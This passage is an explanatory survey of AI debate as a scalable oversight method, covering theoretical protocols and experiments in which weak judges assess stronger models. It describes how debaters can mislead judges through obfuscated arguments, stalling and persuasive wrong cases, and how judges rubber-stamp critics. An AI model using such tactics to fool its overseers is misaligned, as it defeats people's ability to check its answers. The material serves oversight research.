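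Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, report that in 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute required a result about interactive proofs to relativize if it was to be relevant to AI safety. The team's reason was that these methods exist to apply human judgment, which is a black box. The requirement is sensible, but meeting it proves little by itself, since a protocol can relativize and still require the debaters to do something impossible.

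Chen and colleagues try to meet the requirement without a second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method relativizes for every computation. If a result depends on every one of many oracle answers, the judge has to check them all.

One prover is enough, however, when the computation is robust, meaning that errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. Suppose a verdict on a long contract rests on a million human judgments and would stay the same if any 1 percent of them changed. A model that misreported fewer than 1 percent could not alter the verdict. If it misreported more, 300 random checks would catch it about 95 percent of the time. The judge also needs proof that the model asked the right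 questions and combined the answers correctly, and Chen and colleagues show how a single model can supply it. They give a second method for oracles with a simple algebraic structure, and a database can be converted into this form.

### When the judge runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge with unlimited reasoning ability but limited patience. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of facts that both debaters know. The question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these facts. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals N facts, taking turns with the other. The debaters can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it. At the end, the judge forms an estimate e from the revealed facts. If the debaters' answers were a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

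|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of this amount. Whoever was closer to the judge's estimate comes out ahead.

The correct answer wins if it depends on no more than N facts, where N is the number each debater can reveal, because the debater who is right can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant fact, this can fail. Suppose that a contract is valid only if all four of its clauses are lawful, that all four are, and that each debater can reveal three facts. The truthful debater shows that three clauses are lawful, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. If the judge initially gave each clause an independent 5 percent chance of being lawful, the judge's final estimate that the contract is valid is 5 percent, although the correct answer is 100 percent. Debaters who foresee this will both open with 5 percent. Kovařík and Carey prove that, with N +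 1 relevant facts, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

A debater can also win by stalling. The passport objection to Bali looked decisive until Bob mentioned the expedited service. Raising a problem like this takes one turn, but answering it may take several, so a truthful debater can run out of turns before making its own case.

On other questions, every new fact reverses the answer. If the question is whether a contract has an odd number of faulty clauses, and the judge thinks further faults are unlikely, the judge will swing confidently from one side to the other each time a debater reveals another fault. The last speaker then has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of the speakers as a test. If optimal debaters would lead the judge to answer 0.3 in one order and 0.9 in the other, the debate's worst-case error must be at least 0.3, half the difference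 between the two answers.

The model gives better results when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as separate answers to a survey. Each debater then presents its strongest evidence, and the order makes no difference. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, the facts in its favor multiply the odds by 8, 4, 2 and 2, and the facts against it divide them by 8 and 2. With two turns each, the debaters bring the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. All six facts together would give 8 to 1, or 89 percent. The error comes from the evidence that one side had no turns left to present, so it is small when the strongest few facts on each side account for most of that side's effect on the odds.

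Debaters in a feature debate can only reveal single facts, so they can't make the kind of statement that kept the prime-counting debate short. Alice could make one claim about half a million numbers, and Bob could challenge it if it was false. Without such claims, debaters might need a million turns to do what Alice and Bob did in 20. Kovařík and Carey consider these high-level commitments critical to the success of debate.

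### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters can evade commitments of this kind by wording them ambiguously. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions between human debaters with human judges. Debaters on the wrong side often made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy, designed for debates between models, is cross-examination. The organizers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy hasn't seen how the debate continued, it can't tailor its reply.

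The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is false. The opponent can only challenge a step at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Even over 1,000 separate debates, the opponent has only about a 63 percent chance of finding it at least once.

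The judge can't simply side with the challenger, because a true conclusion may also need an argument of 1,000 steps, and an opponent can always insist that one of them must be wrong. Whether the conclusion is true or false, the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked so far has held up. A judge who accepts such arguments until somebody finds a flaw will accept the false one 999 times in 1,000, but rejecting them would mean rejecting every sound argument of that length.

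Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that it has factors without finding them. A debater can still argue that it has none, by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could tell which half to challenge at every split would end up finding a factor. Widely used encryption relies on such numbers being too hard to factor. This is the same halving procedure as in the prime-counting debate, except that Bob no longer knows which half to challenge.

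This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge, who could notice that a proof that the number has factors is far easier to check than a search for them. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their physics debates, where as far as they could tell they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. A debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then repeats the process. It has usually soon made at least one false claim substantial enough to support a false conclusion.

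Sound arguments were also hard to judge. In the partial arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out for correct answers, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between almost 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to rule for the right side.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have checked in full themselves. This excludes many claims, since an expert can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

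### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by requiring a complete argument. In their simplest protocol, the first debater writes out all T steps of the argument, each small enough for a person to judge. The second debater reads them and points to one it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the second debater wins if it is wrong.

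A single false step among 1,000 is now easy to find, because the other debater predicts what a human judge would say about every step. With T steps, the debater on the right side needs computation proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, this is about 20 million basic operations, times some constant. The number of human judgments does not increase with T. Under these conditions, the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie has been proved.

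Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to cover human judges who do not always agree. In one of their examples, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, the organizers ask actual raters, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

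This works only if small errors in the predictions do not grow into large ones. If every prediction is off by at most δ, the probability of the final result must be off by no more than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgments needed then depends on K and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for roughly 20 million judgments of the one disputed step, because the raters' answers must be enough to detect a misprediction as small as one part in 600. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number. Under this protocol, the debater on the right side wins with a probability of at least 60 percent, which repeated debates and a majority vote can raise.

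The main limitation is that the model must supply a complete argument for its answer. A model that drafts a contract, for example, would have to justify every clause in enough detail that a patient person could, in principle, confirm the whole argument. But a model may have reached its answer by learned shortcuts that have no short explanation in human terms, and writing out the long one may be infeasible. Barnes and Christiano had also pointed out that anyone with enough computing power to check every step could skip the debate and run a checker, trained to imitate a human, over the full argument. Debate improves on this because the checker is rewarded for finding errors and a real person settles the disputed step.

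### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims but give the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim but doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates disagree with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the opposite direction. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with a human judgment instead.

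Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can gain on average only if she finds an estimate that is wrong in a direction she can predict. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. A flaw that nobody can find now helps Bob, whereas under the older rules it helped Alice.

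This makes things harder for a truthful Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates as before, he is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim but by only 10 points about each subclaim, so Alice gains just 0.1 by exposing him. If the argument has more levels, Bob can divide his error into even smaller parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion may be off by at most ρε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which favor a drug, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result. An argument that goes d levels deep guarantees a truthful Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ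 is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. A smaller ρ is better because the larger payoff makes the benefit of telling the truth detectable in fewer training debates.

If an argument is not stable, Alice may lose even though her claim is true. The protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims, which is reasonable. But the stability requirement probably excludes most long mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to computer-checked proofs and debating the rest. Chen and colleagues' single-prover method has the same limitation, because it also needs the conclusion to survive a few errors.

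An earlier preprint defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became coauthors found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. The corrected version is from July 2026.

The corrected theorem shows that for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who can hold his own with a limited amount of extra computation. But nobody can run the procedure that the proof uses to construct him, because each step requires the true answers. Bob still has to be found some other way in training. The bound on his computation also grows about eightfold with every additional subclaim per level. With ten subclaims, this factor alone exceeds a billion, so in practice Alice would have to split her claims into only a few parts at a time. Finally, the guarantee concerns average payoffs, so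 it gives debaters a reason to answer correctly but doesn't ensure that the judge is right about any particular question.

### How much the judge has to read

A human judge's time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the number of bits, or single 0s and 1s, that the judge reads from the question and the transcript. It represents the problem as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each combine two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then looks up the gate's output and its two inputs.

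For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. With 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits out of more than a million, and 20 of the 23 only identify which gate to check. The same technique works for every problem in PSPACE, because Alice can write out the judge's checking procedure, gate by gate, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

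The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them, and choosing at random which bits to read could save at most three. For a million-bit question, the minimum is about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that about 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is, but their method would take 63 if the circuit had a million cubed gates, which is still very few.

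These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a check that everyone can write down as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgment, limited debaters and experiments with real language models as open problems. A person judging a debate in ordinary language would also have to read enough of the surrounding argument to understand the disputed step, and a count of bits does not include that effort.

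### Guarantees about truth and guarantees about cost

Some of these results concern which side wins, and others concern how much work it takes to find out.

| Method | Guarantee about truth | Guarantee about cost | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate game | With optimal play, the right side wins on any PSPACE problem | The judge runs in polynomial time | Debaters have unlimited computing power |
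| Single prover with spot checks | A false result is unlikely to pass | Few human judgments | The result survives a small share of wrong answers |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The right side can win, even against an unlimited opponent | Human judgments do not increase with the length of the argument | A complete argument that people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | Correct answers earn more on average | The estimator needs a bounded multiple of the prover's computation | A stable argument, for true claims to win |
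| Debate with a minimal judge | Same as the original game | The judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n | Debaters have unlimited computing power |

Dialectical prompting has no comparable theorem about truth. As in the sorting program example, a synthesis can meet all of Abdali and colleagues' formal requirements and still be false. The proofs about debate rely on an opponent who gains by exposing an error and on a final check by someone outside the exchange, and dialectical prompting has neither. If a model's thesis is that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576 and its antithesis is that there are 82,030, the procedure doesn't require anyone to test whether a particular number, such as 91, is prime.

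## How weak judges do when they watch a debate

The proofs assume that debaters play optimally and that the judge decides the last step correctly. In practice, debaters miss good arguments, and judges overlook good ones that debaters do make. To measure how much this matters, experimenters take questions whose answers they already know, have debaters argue about them, and count how often a weak judge picks the right side.

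Early experiments weakened the judge by restricting its access to a text that the debaters had read. Later ones showed the judge everything but used a less capable model as the judge. Debate did much better in the early experiments. The later ones are closer to the problem of supervising a very capable model, where the user may have all the relevant information and still not understand it.

### Judges who could not read the story

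Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The experimenters mainly chose science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so that judges could not answer from general knowledge.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short passages from the story. Judges had 90 seconds with the full text, too little time to read it. They did worst with only the story, and best with the story and the selected passages but no arguments.

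The writers had not responded to each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counterarguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges answered 74.8 percent of the questions correctly using only the story and the passages, 72.8 percent when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2 percent when they read the counterarguments too. The differences were not statistically significant, and they don't suggest a benefit.

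Michael and colleagues got the first positive result. Their judges could not see the story, but debaters could show them verbatim quotes of up to 250 characters per turn. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges usually started close to 50-50 and reached 84 percent accuracy with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. Under the scoring rule that deducts points for extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 with debate and −1.24 with consultancy. Answering 50 percent at the outset scores −1, so the consultancy judges would have done better on average by doing that.

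When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 argued poorly, and 35 percent of the text it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3 percent for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it defended the right one and 60 percent when a human consultant defended the wrong one.

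Model debaters did better in an experiment reported a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked which quotes really came from the story. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in both studies.

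| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were by changing the model and the number of drafts. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. This supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least on questions where a short quote is enough to refute it.

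### What the quotes contributed

Much of the benefit in these experiments came from the quotes. When Khan and colleagues let debaters quote but not argue, a GPT-4-Turbo judge did better than when debaters could do both. It did worst when they could argue but not quote. The debaters' arguments therefore lowered the judge's accuracy, because they made it easier for the debater on the wrong side to mislead. This matches Parrish and colleagues' result with human judges. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who hadn't read the story could not tell.

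A model judge was right 92.5 percent of the time when it could read the whole story, compared with 76 percent when it relied on debate instead. Debate on this task is a substitute for reading, which can be valuable when the source material is too long for anyone to read. But the task shows little about whether a judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability.

Still, the amount of text judges saw can't fully explain how well they did. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and debaters only 3.5 percent, yet judges did better with debate. The difference seems to come from which passages they saw. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to quote it.

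Opponents often failed to do this, though. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had not used important evidence from the story. In 38 percent, the judge had missed a clear argument (a debate could have both problems). Better debaters would fix the first problem, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

The experiments made the judges' task easier in other ways. Models trained to be helpful and honest tend to avoid lying, and Khan and colleagues found that theirs often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They made this less common by rewriting the prompts and choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend, but a model willing to deceive might argue the wrong side better. The judges also had no stake in what happens in an old science fiction story. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who already held strong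 views on the question, as people would in a debate about politics or medicine.

### Judges who were less able

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to nine tasks. In three, as in the earlier experiments, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, which included math, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the researchers tested four models as the judge.

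Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The researchers also compared debate with letting the judge model answer alone. This is a more demanding test, because a supervisor who does just as well alone doesn't need a debate. When the judges couldn't see the article, debate beat answering alone for all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But every judge did better still when it could read the article.

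On text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone.

The researchers think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was not a weak judge at all. On that reading, the middle two judges are the relevant cases, and their results suggest that debate helps slightly or not at all. The researchers also suspect that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions, not to assess debates. This is plausible, and training the judges to assess debates would be one way to test it. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help, and sometimes made them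 less accurate.

### Why consultancy is a weak baseline

In most of these experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy unfairly easy to beat. Suppose a model answers 75 percent of questions correctly, and a judge believes whatever a consultant says. The judge is right 75 percent of the time if the model chooses which answer to defend, but only 50 percent of the time if the experimenter assigns the answer by coin toss. A debate that brought this judge to 70 percent would beat consultancy with assigned answers by 20 points, but fall 5 points short of consultancy where the model chooses.

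Judges also get less information from an assigned consultancy, because half of the consultancies argue only for the wrong answer, while a debate always includes a case for the right one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this effect from that of debaters responding to each other by also giving judges two independent consultants who defend opposite answers. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5 percent of the time with one consultant, 82.2 percent with two and 82.5 percent with debate, so nearly all of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 percent, so the exchange between debaters may also have helped.

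Michael and colleagues assigned wrong answers to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training has taught a model to be persuasive regardless of the truth. Assigning them half the time also makes consultancy comparable to debate, where exactly one of the two answers is right. The baseline is a reasonable stress test, but beating it would not show that debate improves on the way people use models now. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their own consultancy baseline is probably weak for this reason.

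Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, has a different flaw, because a judge who always agrees matches the consultant's accuracy, which may be high, without contributing anything. The judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* were about as likely to believe an open consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching form of debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected the first debater's wrong answers much more often than they rejected an open consultant's, but they also accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same as in open consultancy when nothing was hidden from the judge, and lower when the article was hidden.

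Catching wrong answers probably matters more for training than these averages suggest, because a model won't improve if the judge rewards every answer.

### A critic that can agree

Elasky and colleagues addressed both problems in May 2026. They compared debate with open consultancy, let the judge see everything, and used a measure that gives a low score to a judge who agrees with every answer.

In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy, the proposer defends the same kind of solution alone. They used 976 programming problems, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the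 full problem and the proposed solution.

Each of the five pairings combined a stronger model, as proposer and critic, with a weaker model from the same developer as judge. Some pairs differed widely in ability. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. On the programming problems, the gaps were 8 to 14 percentage points.

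This is not adversarial debate in the strict sense, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win or lose together. The prompts for the programming problems described the exchange as a collaborative review. One commenter on Elasky and colleagues' write-up, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, said that the design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that oversight research should test the adversarial case. They agreed that their design was not adversarial. They chose it because an opponent forced to attack correct solutions would have made the comparison with open consultancy less fair.

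### Scoring a judge that tends to agree

Their measure is called macro-F1. It gives the judge one score for recognizing correct solutions and another for recognizing incorrect ones, then averages the two. Each score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

With incorrect solutions as the positive class, true positives (TP) are the incorrect solutions that the judge rejects, false positives (FP) are the correct solutions that it rejects, and false negatives (FN) are the incorrect solutions that it accepts.

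Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60 percent. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A second judge accepts 50 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 40 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is only 10 points higher, at 70 percent, but its macro-F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 can therefore rise sharply when a judge starts to reject wrong answers, even if accuracy rises much less.

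Judges' macro-F1 was about 14 points (0.14) higher with debate than with consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and Gemini, and about 16 points higher for Claude Opus. The difference was not significant for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. Part of the larger Qwen pair's gain came from the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

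The following month, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added math problems in an update to their online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution but no speeches, and "one critique" means it also saw the critic's opening statement.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
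|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Math | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
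| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Math | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Math | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The three pairings that improved on code and logic did so mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions. As a share of all verdicts, these endorsements fell by between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points. With Gemini, they fell from 18.3 to 8.3 percent. These drops are large relative to the number of wrong solutions, since most solutions were correct. About 26 percent of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge endorsed roughly three in five of these after a consultancy and roughly one in three after a debate. The share of verdicts that wrongly rejected a correct solution changed by less than 3 points in all three pairings.

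The math results show that even open consultancy can be a weak baseline. In all three pairings, the judge did worse after hearing the consultant than when it saw only the answer, because the consultant persuaded it to accept wrong solutions. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone. Debate beat both baselines only with the larger Qwen pair.

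Math is also a less reliable test. Elasky and colleagues left it out of the original paper because graders check only the final number. In one of their trial debates, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted a crucial step without checking it.

### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarizing it.

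The first condition compares the critic's macro-F1 with the score of a judge that sees only the answer. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings that improved on code and logic. With gpt-oss on code it scored slightly lower, and with the smaller Qwen pair it scored less than a point higher, so the judge had almost nothing to learn from it. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate didn't help, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

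As a test of the second condition, Claude Opus read transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. The judges in the successful pairings nearly always had, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The presence of a critic seems to have led both this judge and the smaller Qwen judge to check less for themselves.

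A programming problem about trees shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a tree in which the subtree sizes add up to a given total, where a node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The proposer's program accepted any total at least as large as the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the minimum is higher. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge then tested the program with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that it accepted this impossible request, and rejected the program.

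In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that a program would fail when its input was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of test cases and wrote that the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The code had no such special case, but the judge approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

The two conditions fit the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Also, no person checked Claude Opus's labels.

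The update also casts doubt on how much the judges checked solutions independently. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall, roughly how often a judge correctly identified a solution as right or wrong. For the larger Qwen judge, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected, because problems that mislead a critic are probably hard for the judge too. But they conclude that the judges were probably mostly "rubber stamping" the critics' verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

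If that is right, a developer could get nearly the same result by asking the critic directly, without a judge. But the judge is there so that the developer doesn't have to trust the stronger model. This experiment did not reward the critic for misleading anyone, and the judge might adopt a deceptive critic's verdict just as readily.

### One critique is enough

The speeches after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. With the Opus models, using a single critique instead of a full debate also cut the cost per puzzle from about $1.55 to about $0.76.

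Earlier experiments also showed no clear benefit from longer debates. The DeepMind researchers found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues got the best results from model judges after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate after that.

These experiments are hard to treat as tests of the theory because the language models did not narrow their disagreements. In the prime-counting debate, each exchange halves the disputed range, and the judge learns nothing decisive until the twentieth. The models instead stated their best objection at once and then mostly repeated it. The experiments therefore show that a good objection helps, but they provide little evidence about whether a long debate can help a judge answer a very hard question. Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches might still be useful in training, which they did not study.

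### Do the gains hold up?

Macro-F1 could exaggerate the benefit of debate. The commenter who objected to the non-adversarial design also pointed out that it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers, even if they do so at random. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by about 11 points with Gemini and with Opus, by 7.6 points with the larger Qwen pair on code, and by 2.5 to 5 points in the two successful math pairings. Most of these gains are smaller than the macro-F1 gains, but all five are statistically significant.

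To test whether debate wins only because it uses more computing power, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair, and it made the judge worse with the smaller pair. On code, at least, an independent check of the solution helped the judge more than extra advocacy did.

The choice of problems mattered more. In an earlier experiment on a different set of programming problems, debate had made judges much worse. They endorsed 90 percent of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attributed this to the benchmark, having found ambiguous instructions, faulty tests or other defects in 57 percent of its problems. Their explanation is convincing for this benchmark. But most questions people ask are also ambiguous, and few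 come with hidden tests, so results from well-defined problems may be a poor guide to how debate would work on everyday questions.

### How wide a gap debate can bridge

A critic helps less as the judge gets stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a copy of the debater model, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after a consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after a debate. The advantage of debate fell from 14 points to about 3, and with a simpler prompt it was no longer statistically significant.

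A judge can also be too weak to benefit, as Gemma 7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were. Debate seems to help most in between, when the judge could not have found the flaw alone but can confirm it once somebody points it out. If so, the benefit depends on the gap in ability between debater and judge, and newer models will not automatically do better unless the judge also improves.

Engels studied this distance with Elo ratings, treating debate as a game between a judge and the debaters trying to mislead it. If the judge's rating is G and the debater's is H, the judge's chance of success is

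1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A judge has a 50 percent chance of winning against a debater with an equal rating, and about a 64 percent chance with a lead of 100 points. These ratings measure skill in the debate game, which can differ from general ability. On three of the four sets of questions, judges with greater general ability judged better, while more able debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. On the fourth, general ability made little difference to either role. These results are encouraging for debate, but in a game about hiding malicious code, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer.

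A single weak judge still may not be able to supervise every model. Engels's estimate of a 51.7 percent chance of success across a 400-point gap already allows the gap to be split into several steps. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each work 80 percent of the time would all succeed only about 51 percent of the time. Extra steps are worthwhile only if they make each step much more likely to succeed.

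## Cooperative and competitive protocols compared directly

A weak judge has less to do if the two models settle their disagreement before the judge sees it. Jiang and colleagues propose replacing debate with disagreement resolution, in which each model reads the other's reasoning, identifies where the two conflict, and then keeps or switches its answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cooperative way to find errors in other models' answers. Both papers compare cooperation with competition using the same models and questions, and cooperation does better by a wide margin in both. The size of the margin depends heavily on how weak the judge is and how the experimenters score the results.

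### Looking for the crux

One question in Jiang and colleagues' experiments used a puzzle in which players must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The models had to choose which of five numbers was a correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, which is 3 + 3, but 6 and the two sevens cannot make 24.

In a fixed-side debate, GPT-4o had to defend the answer 6 for five rounds. It proposed multiplying 3 by 7 and adding 3, which uses only three of the four numbers. In the fourth round it conceded that Claude's solution was valid but objected that the fractions made it complicated, and it kept arguing for 6. The debate worked, since the judge ruled for 3/7, but GPT-4o spent much of it defending an answer for which it had no valid argument.

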